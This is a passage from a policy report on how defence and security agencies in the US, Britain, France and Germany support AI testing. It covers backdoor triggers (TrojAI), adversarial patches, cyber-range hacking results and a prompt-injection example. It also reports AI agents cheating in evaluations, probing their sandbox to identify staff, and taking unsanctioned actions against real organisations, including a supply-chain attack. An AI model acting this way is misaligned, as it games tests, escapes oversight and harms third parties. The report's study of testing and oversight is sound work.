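The cuts also ended the office's outside support. The Pentagon notified the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplies the office's analysts and manages its test data, that it was terminating all the institute's work for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Test staff lost access to the central data for about two months. They also lost some secure workspaces, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

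In March 2026 DOT&E published its yearly report, signed by Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists shortages across military testing, including a shortage of software and data specialists who can measure the performance and risk of AI systems. Cyber test teams also need to learn more about attacks that use AI. The office planned to study which skills the recent staff cuts had removed.

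By 31 July 2026 the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website. In August, members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to put them back, pointing out that all were unclassified. They also asked for the analysis behind the cuts, which the Pentagon had not supplied. The 2026 defence act already required the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job.

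### Deceptive inputs and hidden triggers

Two research agencies have studied attacks on AI models themselves. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies.

In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to deal with inputs designed to fool a model, such as a printed patch. Designers of a defence tend to test it against attacks they have already thought of, so GARD's researchers built Armory, a testbed that runs the same attacks on different defences so that others can compare the results. They also contributed to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM had started, and released more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. In 2024 DARPA passed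 GARD's tools to CDAO. The following year it started SABER, a programme to build a red team that attacks the AI in battlefield systems.

IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for hidden triggers in AI models. An attacker who can alter a small part of a model's training data can train it to behave normally until a particular signal appears in its input. A road sign classifier might read every sign correctly unless the sign has a small yellow square on it, in which case it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests will miss this unless the tester happens to include the trigger.

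NIST ran TrojAI's tests. In the first round, it supplied 1,000 image classifiers, about half of them with planted triggers, for researchers to study. They then submitted detection programs, which NIST ran on further models that the researchers had not seen. For each model, a detector gave a probability p that the model contained a trigger. Its score was the average over all models of:

loss = −ln(p) if the model has a trigger, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

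A detector that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69, and the programme's target was half of that. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Rating a clean model 99% likely to be compromised gives a loss of 4.6, almost seven times the loss for answering 50%.

This exercise would be hard to repeat with frontier models. Many of the detectors learned to recognise triggers from hundreds of sample models already labelled as having a trigger or not, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of frontier models for this purpose. A real attacker could also use a different kind of trigger from the one the organisers chose. Even so, TrojAI is the clearest case of intelligence funding producing test methods at NIST, the civilian agency that also houses the American AI testing centre.

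### What a civilian tester can reuse

Software is the easiest thing to share, because anyone can download Armory, the toolbox and the Pentagon's open-source test programs. But most of this software deals with image recognition, so someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a virus would have to write most of the tools from scratch.

The military's test ranges are mainly for flying, sailing and shooting. The shortages that DOT&E listed include airspace for long-range missiles, realistic target submarines and ships that track missile flights. Such resources don't help with questions about biology or nuclear design. Cyber ranges, which are networks built for practising attack and defence, would be much more useful because an AI agent could attack a realistic copy of a military network without harming anyone. But the test office wants more of these ranges, with better simulated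 traffic, for the Pentagon's own work, and civilian testers would have to wait for access.

The Pentagon's people are probably worth more to AI testing than its datasets or machines. CDAO and the NSA were founding members of the TRAINS taskforce. According to NIST, each member would lend its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, help develop new evaluations and take part in joint red-teaming. The announcement did not name any person, dataset or machine that the Pentagon had supplied. One of the taskforce's subjects is conventional military capabilities, where Pentagon testers have an obvious advantage because an officer who has planned air defences can tell whether a model's advice on defeating them would work.

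Classification limits this help as it limits NNSA's. Data on how enemy radars and missiles perform would make excellent test questions, but a civilian engineer without a clearance cannot see it. Mission priority also limits the help, because Pentagon testers work for commanders who are waiting for equipment. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight so that weapons would arrive sooner. An office that went from 126 posts to 45 will find it hard to lend anyone. Taking part in TRAINS also does not protect CDAO from political decisions about which companies the Pentagon may work with, as the dispute with Anthropic showed.

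Military tests also have a different purpose from civilian tests for dangerous capabilities. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says, "The focus of OT&E [operational test and evaluation] will always be the warfighter." Military testers want to know whether a system works for the soldier using it. Civilians testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities often hope that it will not work, at least for a user who wants to make a weapon. A model that gives clear, accurate and patient advice would do well in the military test and alarm people in the civilian one.

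This difference is smaller than it looks, because both testers have to measure what a person can achieve with the system and can do so in much the same way. In an operational test, typical users carry out a realistic task with the equipment. An uplift trial does the same but adds a second group for comparison. The Los Alamos biology study was in effect a small operational test of ChatGPT with novices as the users. Its main weaknesses were an easy task and too few participants, which military testers know how to avoid. They could help design a larger trial without knowing any biology or using secret information.

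Live-fire testing is another parallel, since it is partly meant to find out how much damage a weapon can do. Military testers are used to measuring harmful effects carefully on stand-in targets. Testers in biology need similar stand-ins, like the harmless bacteria at Los Alamos.

The Pentagon has less to teach about testing generative AI. Its operational test manual excluded generative models in December 2024, by which time Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had already tested unreleased ones together. Military testers who need to write the missing procedures could learn a good deal from these civilian institutes, particularly about how to elicit a model's capabilities.

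## GCHQ and defence scientists in Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain also tests frontier models through a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, and security officials have been close to it from the beginning. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak traced the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security.

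According to the AI Security Institute, the taskforce that preceded it recruited an advisory board of "national security and ML [machine learning] leaders" in 11 weeks. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, does much the same work as the NSA. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. The third important source of expertise is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Its scientists at Porton Down, in southern England, study how to protect people from chemical and biological weapons.

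### Staff, clearances and computers

The institute had a little over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and says it now has more than 100, with experience in companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Some of its policy, operations and strategy staff came from Downing Street and the national security community. Security experience therefore seems more common among the people who deal with the rest of government than among those who write the tests.

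In Britain, people who regularly handle Secret material normally need Security Check clearance. Those who work unsupervised with Top Secret material need Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about their private life. The institute's public description of its staff does not include how many hold either clearance. A researcher who has just moved from California may not have lived in Britain long enough for the usual checks. If only a few testers have Developed Vetting, they have to write and mark every test based on GCHQ's most sensitive knowledge.

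Computing power is less of a problem for the institute, which has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource and the government's exascale supercomputer programme. It shares these machines with other researchers.

Ample computing power also makes the tests more accurate. In summer 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A tester who stops an agent early to save money will probably underrate it.

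### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

In November 2024 the government launched a second body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), with the security agencies as named partners. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, presented it as a response to hostile states. He cited North Korea, which the United States had accused of trying to use AI to write malware faster and look for weaknesses in networks.

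The laboratory started with £8.22 million of government money, which ministers hoped would attract investment from industry under what they called a "catalytic" model. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the Foreign Office, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal, according to Sims in *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research*. The AI Security Institute is also a partner.

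LASR mainly does research, whereas the institute is best known for measuring what companies' models can do. The laboratory aims to reduce "risks to and from AI" and to turn its research into commercial products, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. A risk to AI might be an attacker tampering with the data a bank uses to train its fraud detector. Neither Sims nor the Turing Institute mentions any role for LASR in testing companies' models before release. LASR's initial funding was about an eighth of what the institute now gets each year.

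The two bodies' subjects still overlap, and the institute has published research that LASR could just as well have done. In October 2025, for example, it published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that attackers may be able to corrupt a model through its training data more easily than researchers had believed.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that the name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

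Sims reported that Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the new name described work the institute was already doing, although the government now also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The government also named Dstl, the NCSC and LASR as partners of the institute, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

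The institute has since published its approach to AI-generated child abuse images and a method for measuring how much a text-based model could help with three kinds of complex fraud and cybercrime. Civilian testers can study crime more easily than weapons design because less of the information requires a high-level clearance. Fraud cases go through open courts, and banks have their own investigators.

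The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the partnership with Dstl, interpreting it as a sign that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems introduce security weaknesses of their own. Kyle justified the institute's new name by the danger of criminals and hostile states misusing AI, not by any military use. But Dstl also advises the armed forces on new technology, so its scientists could reasonably want to learn from the institute's tests as well as help with them.

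### A director from GCHQ, and his successor

In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. He replaced its founding director, Oliver Ilott, whom the science department had promoted. The appointment would probably strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence agencies, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had also run an AI research laboratory and helped lead the response to major terrorist incidents, according to his official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*.

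A director with this background knows which GCHQ team studies a particular problem and what its managers are likely to share. He can also help an agency express what it knows in a less sensitive form, as NNSA did with its list of nuclear indicators. The institute would lose most of these advantages if he left.

Beaumont stayed for less than a year. In August 2026 he returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had been head of safety at the original taskforce and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

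Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had worked at OpenAI before joining the institute. Judging by their published careers, none of the three came from an intelligence agency.

The new directors also inherited the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. That is a serious risk for an institute whose staff could earn far more at an AI company. But the institute may find it easier to ask the agencies for help, because the Cabinet Office has long housed the officials who support the National Security Council.

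Parliament has had more trouble getting the institute's attention. In September 2026, Byrne complained to de Zoete that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its July request for a meeting, and that the reply proposed a date when its members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

On 30 November the institute published a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

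### A simulated attack on a company network

The institute's tests of AI models' hacking ability are the best public example of its work. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos before release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results less than two weeks later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

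The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A few weeks later the institute compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

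Each of these challenges tests a separate skill, but a real attacker has to combine many skills without getting stuck. The institute therefore also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate zones. Staff at the security company SpecterOps helped build it, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

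The AI agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details and use them to move from machine to machine. The institute divided the attack into 32 steps, and an agent that completes the last one controls the whole network. The testers count completed steps, so they can also compare agents that never finish.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack.

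A long chain is hard because errors add up. If an agent has the same chance p of getting past each step, its chance of finishing is:

chance of finishing = p³²

Finishing 3 times in 10 corresponds to a success rate of about 96.3% on each step, and finishing 6 times in 10 to about 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but a small gain in reliability per step can double the number of complete attacks.

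In May the institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview and on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. These are the results for both ranges.

| Model | Date of report | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
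| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the April results give no good reason to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5. The rise from three successes to six is also weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, because no model had solved it before.

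The AI Security Institute concluded from the newer version that a model's abilities can improve sharply without a new release. If a government tests a model only once, before launch, the results can therefore be out of date within weeks.

The ranges are also much easier than most real targets. They are small, nobody defends them, and the agent already has access to the network when it starts. On a real network, security software or an alert administrator might notice the intruder at step 5 and lock the account.

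Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos, and some pointed out that OpenAI had released the equally capable GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* The institute's results are compatible with this criticism. They are good evidence that these models can carry out a long attack on a poorly protected network, but they don't show how the models would do against a good security team. The institute is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

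Cheating is another difficulty. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found AI agents cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the hidden text by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it has not shown, so testers have to read records of what it did. The institute has released free software to help them do this.

The institute published all these results on its website, including the number of attempts and the limits of the ranges. The NSA has published nothing comparable. The British tests were probably easier to publish because they do not seem to depend on secret flaws or on intelligence about a particular country's hackers.

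### What the agencies have visibly contributed

The institute's leaders and ministers tend to describe its work with the security agencies in general terms. Hogarth spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community" in February 2025. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, said that the institute works with that community and with government experts. Neither specified how many people, questions or hours are involved. More detail is public about some agencies than others.

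| Organisation | What the government announced | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | Partner in LASR | Its former chief AI officer ran the institute for less than a year |
| NCSC | Partner of the institute and of LASR | Two pieces of joint work |
| Dstl | Partner of the institute and of LASR | Nothing in the institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 |
| Home Office | Partner on criminal misuse | Published work on fraud, cybercrime and child abuse images |

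Both pieces of work with the NCSC are about defence. The first, in September 2025, looked at whether AI companies could adopt a practice from software security, in which researchers report flaws privately so that the company can fix them. For AI, these reports would cover ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The second, in spring 2026, was about how people defending networks can use advanced AI. This work is useful, but it draws on the NCSC's public role as an adviser, not on GCHQ's secret knowledge of how states attack.

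Outsiders would probably see little of the agencies' secret help. If GCHQ staff wrote test questions based on a foreign agency's methods, neither GCHQ nor the institute would advertise it, and the results would go to ministers and perhaps to the developer. The short list of joint publications is therefore weak evidence that the agencies do little.

The 32-step attack, one of the published tests, seems not to have needed the secret knowledge that the UK government used to justify having a government tester. A private company with good engineers and early access to Mythos could probably have built and run it. The institute's advantage here was that Anthropic trusted it with the model, perhaps partly because it is part of government.

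The agencies know a great deal about containing dangerous work, and the institute plainly needs that knowledge. In April 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software) had worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of its research. That summer, during a routine cyber evaluation, its agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

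The institute disclosed the incident itself, and on 1 October it described its security changes and the work still to do. In August Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded publicly to recent incidents in AI testing. According to the NCSC, he warned that detecting problems afterwards "will not be enough" and that developers and users need strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. He did not name the institute or mention any help that the NCSC had given it.

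Dstl's help would be the hardest to replace. A company can hire good hackers, but very few people outside Porton Down and similar laboratories have handled nerve agents. In October 2026 the institute published two studies of biological AI. One found that leaving dangerous data out of a protein model's training makes it safer, but that further training may undo the benefit. The other tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. Civilian scientists can do both studies without Dstl, but they would need its chemists to judge whether a chatbot's advice would get a novice past the difficult steps in making a nerve agent. The institute has good reason not to publish the answer.

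## Cybersecurity agencies as AI testers in France and Germany

France and Germany rely on security agencies that defend networks but, unlike GCHQ and the NSA, do not collect signals intelligence. These are ANSSI, the French national agency for the security of information systems, and BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In each country, a separate foreign intelligence service collects signals intelligence.

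ANSSI and BSI therefore learn about attacks mostly by examining the malware that intruders leave behind and helping ministries, hospitals and companies recover. This work gives them good material for a realistic hacking test. They know less about which secret flaws foreign hackers are keeping for later use, unless an intelligence service or an ally tells them.

### Certificates and licensed laboratories

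Both agencies certify security products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer first writes down what its product protects and against what kind of attacker. It then pays a private laboratory licensed by the agency to check those claims and try to break the product. The laboratory reports to the agency, which reviews the work and decides whether to issue a certificate. The agencies also advise the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services.

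A full evaluation can take a year or more, so ANSSI also offers a quicker one with a fixed amount of a specialist's time, normally 25 working days. BSI has a similar scheme, and the two agencies recognise each other's certificates from these quicker evaluations.

The licensing system would carry over to AI models fairly well. A government could license private laboratories to run the many tests that need no secret knowledge, and withdraw the licence of any that gave its customers overly favourable results. The fixed budget would be useful for testing safeguards. A result such as "Skilled testers failed to get round the refusals in 25 days" is modest but precise, and a buyer could compare it across models. A fixed budget is riskier for testing dangerous capabilities, because a tester who stops early may underestimate the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute found with its hacking tests.

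Other parts of product certification fit AI testing badly. A certificate confirms something the manufacturer wants to prove, whereas a government testing a frontier model is often looking for an ability the developer would rather the model did not have. A certificate also covers only one version of a product, and developers change their models every few weeks.

### INESIA, a French institute made of existing bodies

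In slides on AI and cybersecurity, ANSSI calls itself the national authority on cyber issues linked to AI. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, covers wider questions about AI. France inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, ten days before hosting an international AI summit in Paris.

INESIA coordinates staff at four existing organisations and is not a new legal body. The four are ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and LNE (LNE, 2025). Inria is the national computer science research institute. PEReN is a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. LNE is the national measurement laboratory and has tested AI for more than 15 years.

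The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry. ANSSI is part of the secretariat, so security officials have a strong position in the institute even though three of its four members are civilian. The government gave INESIA three areas of work: systemic risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of models.

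LNE has the longest testing record. It has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations, or roughly 100 a year, of systems for language, image processing and robotics. The American centre had completed a little over 40 by May 2026. The totals are not comparable, because measuring a speech recogniser's error rate is a much smaller job than testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge. But LNE already knows how to build repeatable tests, which newer institutes have had to learn.

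The French government called INESIA a first in Europe in a document on its AI plans, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025). Britain had set up its own institute more than a year earlier, so the claim holds at best for the European Union.

ANSSI's most visible AI event that winter was an exercise linked to the February summit, held at Campus Cyber, a cybersecurity centre outside Paris. Participants from the AI and cybersecurity communities worked through 11 guiding questions about attacks on AI systems. In its review, ANSSI (2025) also counted 57 press articles about the exercise. An exercise like this can show a bank that its staff do not know who should switch off a compromised chatbot, but it does not measure what any model can do.

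France took part in more direct tests through the international network of AI safety institutes. In 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants compared testing methods as much as models and published what they learned. The exercise was useful practice, but it did not give France its own assessment of whether a new model was dangerous.

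INESIA's four members also do not include France's atomic energy commission, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, or its defence procurement agency (DGA), which employs experts in defence against chemical and biological weapons. INESIA may be able to reach these experts easily, because the secretariat that steers it already coordinates defence and security policy, and ANSSI (2026) lists the DGA among its regular institutional contacts. If French officials have asked warhead designers to test a chatbot, they would have good reason to keep it secret.

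### BSI's criteria for AI

As early as 2021, BSI published a catalogue of criteria for cloud-based AI services, covering areas such as robustness, data quality, explainability and bias. Auditors use it to check whether a provider tests its system properly, for example against manipulated inputs. The audit therefore depends largely on the provider's tests, whereas Britain's institute tests systems itself.

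Most of this expertise is in Saarbrücken, near the French border, where BSI opened a site on the university campus in 2021. In November 2025 the site had about 30 staff and two AI units, according to Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*. One unit works on the security of AI, and the other on evaluation methods and consumer protection. The staff develop test criteria, methods and tools, study new attacks on AI systems, and track how criminals use AI in attacks. Britain's institute has more than three times as many technical staff.

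BSI writes many of its papers with other countries' agencies, and ANSSI is a frequent partner. Kühn lists a 2025 paper led by ANSSI on building trust in AI by analysing cyber risks. The two agencies also wrote design principles for systems built on large language models. These apply "zero trust", the rule in network security that no user or program gets access just because it is already inside the network. For example, an AI assistant hijacked by a malicious email should not be able to send money. The agencies warn against blindly trusting a model's output and advise against letting such systems run without human oversight.

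ANSSI and BSI have also worked with the other G7 countries on a software bill of materials for AI, a list of the parts that make up a system. It was published in May 2026, according to ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. A hospital with such a list could quickly check whether its diagnostic tool contained a model newly found to be compromised. All this advice is for people who build or buy AI systems. It would help a tester attack a model's defences, but not judge whether the model can break into a bank's computers.

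### Two regulators and the AI Act

BSI also helps enforce the AI Act, the 2024 EU law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Each member state names its own authorities to apply most of the rules. In July 2026, Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks.

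If BSI suspects that a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, is poorly protected against attack, it informs the responsible authority, which decides whether to act. BSI and the Federal Network Agency also jointly write instructions for testing such systems. BSI holds these duties until Germany names the authority that will enforce a separate EU law on the security of digital products. BSI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), its evidence to parliament, calls cooperation with the Federal Network Agency the core of the bill.

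The German law applies to AI systems, meaning finished products and services. It gives BSI and the network regulator no power over the general-purpose models those systems are built on, because the AI Act reserves that power for the European Commission.

### Germany's new institute

Germany now has a national institute as well. The National Security Council, a committee of ministers chaired by the chancellor, decided to create one on 8 June 2026, two years after Germany joined nine other governments and the European Union in backing such bodies at a summit in Seoul. The immediate reason was probably Claude Mythos. German officials at first had no access to the model while it was finding old flaws in widely used software, according to dpa's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. BSI told the news agency that it was in contact with Anthropic. Public debate centred on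 whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

The institute, AISI Deutschland, officially started work in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" body that draws on staff at BSI and the Federal Network Agency, under the interior and digital ministries. BSI handles security, or protection against attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency handles safety, which covers unintended errors such as a medical AI overlooking a tumour, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*.

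This division suits a product safety office better than a tester of frontier models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real companies' systems during tests that summer without anyone asking them to. Such a break-in is both an unintended error and a cyber attack, and dpa-AFX pointed out that the line between the two is not always clear. Chemical and biological weapons fall outside both agencies' ordinary work. Germany has scientists who study defence against these weapons, mainly in the armed forces, but they are not part of the core team. Germany has no nuclear weapons laboratory.

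*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) calls the institute's mandate the most consequential open question. The security council seemed to be thinking mainly of cybersecurity. Outside proposals would add weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and the digital ministry has promised a second phase with a wider remit. Pralle and colleagues would also include specialised models, such as those trained on genomes, which could help design a pathogen without meeting the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

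The institute's budget and legal form are also undecided. Proposals for the budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to what Britain spends. But German rules generally stop federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, so even a well-funded institute could lose applicants to AI companies. Pralle and colleagues suggest a state-owned limited company like SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. A special law lets SPRIND exceed the pay limit where there are compelling reasons and keep 30% of its yearly allocation for flexible use across budget years. Becoming a company would not by itself give the institute these freedoms, because they come from SPRIND's own law.

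Industry wants a law for another reason, to give the institute access to classified material. *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for a legal basis that would allow this in the medium term. BSI handles secrets every day, but a separate company with newly hired staff would have to obtain security clearances and secure rooms, as Britain's institute did. Separating the institute from BSI would make it more attractive to engineers but, at first, less able to test anything secret.

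The choice of city matters for the same reason. Berlin is close to the ministries that will read the institute's assessments, some of which will be classified, but most of BSI's AI specialists are at the other end of the country. The state of Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken and offered to help with the rent. Germany has not chosen a location for the second phase.

### The UK–Germany statement

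On 30 June 2026, three weeks after the council's decision, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. They promised to share good practice in evaluating AI, including its effects on cybersecurity, to align research priorities and to exchange knowledge between their teams. *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, names the British science department and the AI Security Institute on one side, and the German digital and interior ministries and the planned institute on the other.

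The statement does not promise to share model access, secret questions or the results of particular tests. It also names no intelligence agency, so any exchange between BSI and GCHQ's cybersecurity staff would continue through existing channels. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, added the reservation that the cooperation reflects Germany's EU membership and the powers of the EU's AI Office.

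The practical value for Germany is learning how to test. British staff know how to build a cyber range, how many attempts a model needs and how agents cheat. A German team could learn this from them in months, while working it out alone might take a year or two. Britain had already announced plans to work with France, Germany and Canada as fellow "middle powers", according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The British science department named in the statement existed only until the reorganisation in July.

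### What the AI Act gives the Commission

Under the EU treaties, national security remains each member state's own responsibility, so the AI Act does not affect national security powers, whichever body a government assigns them to. The Act also exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so ANSSI can test a chatbot for the French government's security purposes without asking the EU for permission. The EU treaties also let France withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A commercial model stays under the Act even if an intelligence agency also uses it, so a company cannot escape the EU's rules by selling a copy to a defence ministry.

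The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check for itself, in several steps, whether they comply.

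1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with a formal alert.
3. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
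4. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing, provided they are independent of AI developers.
5. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

The American and British testing centres can only ask for a model. The Commission has legal power under the Act, but that power is weaker before a model's release because the Act's duties apply mainly to models supplied in the EU. The Commission can do little if a developer keeps a new model in America or gives it only to a few partners there. The German government could not have used the Act to get Mythos in April in any case, because the power belongs to the Commission and had not yet taken effect.

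### Whether national agencies help the Commission test

The Commission, unlike France, can use the Act to demand a model, but it lacks France's weapons laboratory and intelligence service. National agencies could help by lending the AI Office people or tests, but so far the cooperation seems looser. The German digital ministry reported in August that its new team was already in contact with the AI Office, according to Pralle and colleagues. German law provides for help in the other direction, through an act in the Bundesgesetzblatt that lets national authorities call on the EU's panel of scientists. For its own testing, the AI Office invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with risks that included weapons and cyber attacks.

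Lending secret tests would be awkward even among friendly governments. The Commission has rules and cleared staff for classified documents, but a national agency would still have to trust it with questions that reveal the agency's concerns. If the Commission fines a developer because its model failed a test, the developer also has a legal right to answer the case against it and will want to see the questions, which French weapons scientists would not want to explain to a company's lawyers. National agencies could more easily advise the AI Office on where to look and let it build tests that it can disclose.

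Information can also reach regulators, which developers dislike. The Federal Network Agency may ask the Commission to use its powers over a general-purpose model when it needs help with its own supervision. The German law also allows the authorities that enforce the AI Act to exchange trade secrets where strictly necessary and to use them in proceedings. A developer that volunteers an unreleased model to AISI Deutschland therefore deals with staff whose home agencies are regulators. Pralle and colleagues recommend that the institute give those agencies only general findings and nothing about a particular developer. That would protect the institute's access to models, but an official who learned of a dangerous model might have to withhold that information from a colleague who could act on it.

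### How the two hosts compare

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | INESIA, January 2025 | AISI Deutschland, August 2026 |
| Core members | ANSSI, Inria, LNE, PEReN | BSI, Federal Network Agency |
| Steered by | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Interior and digital ministries |
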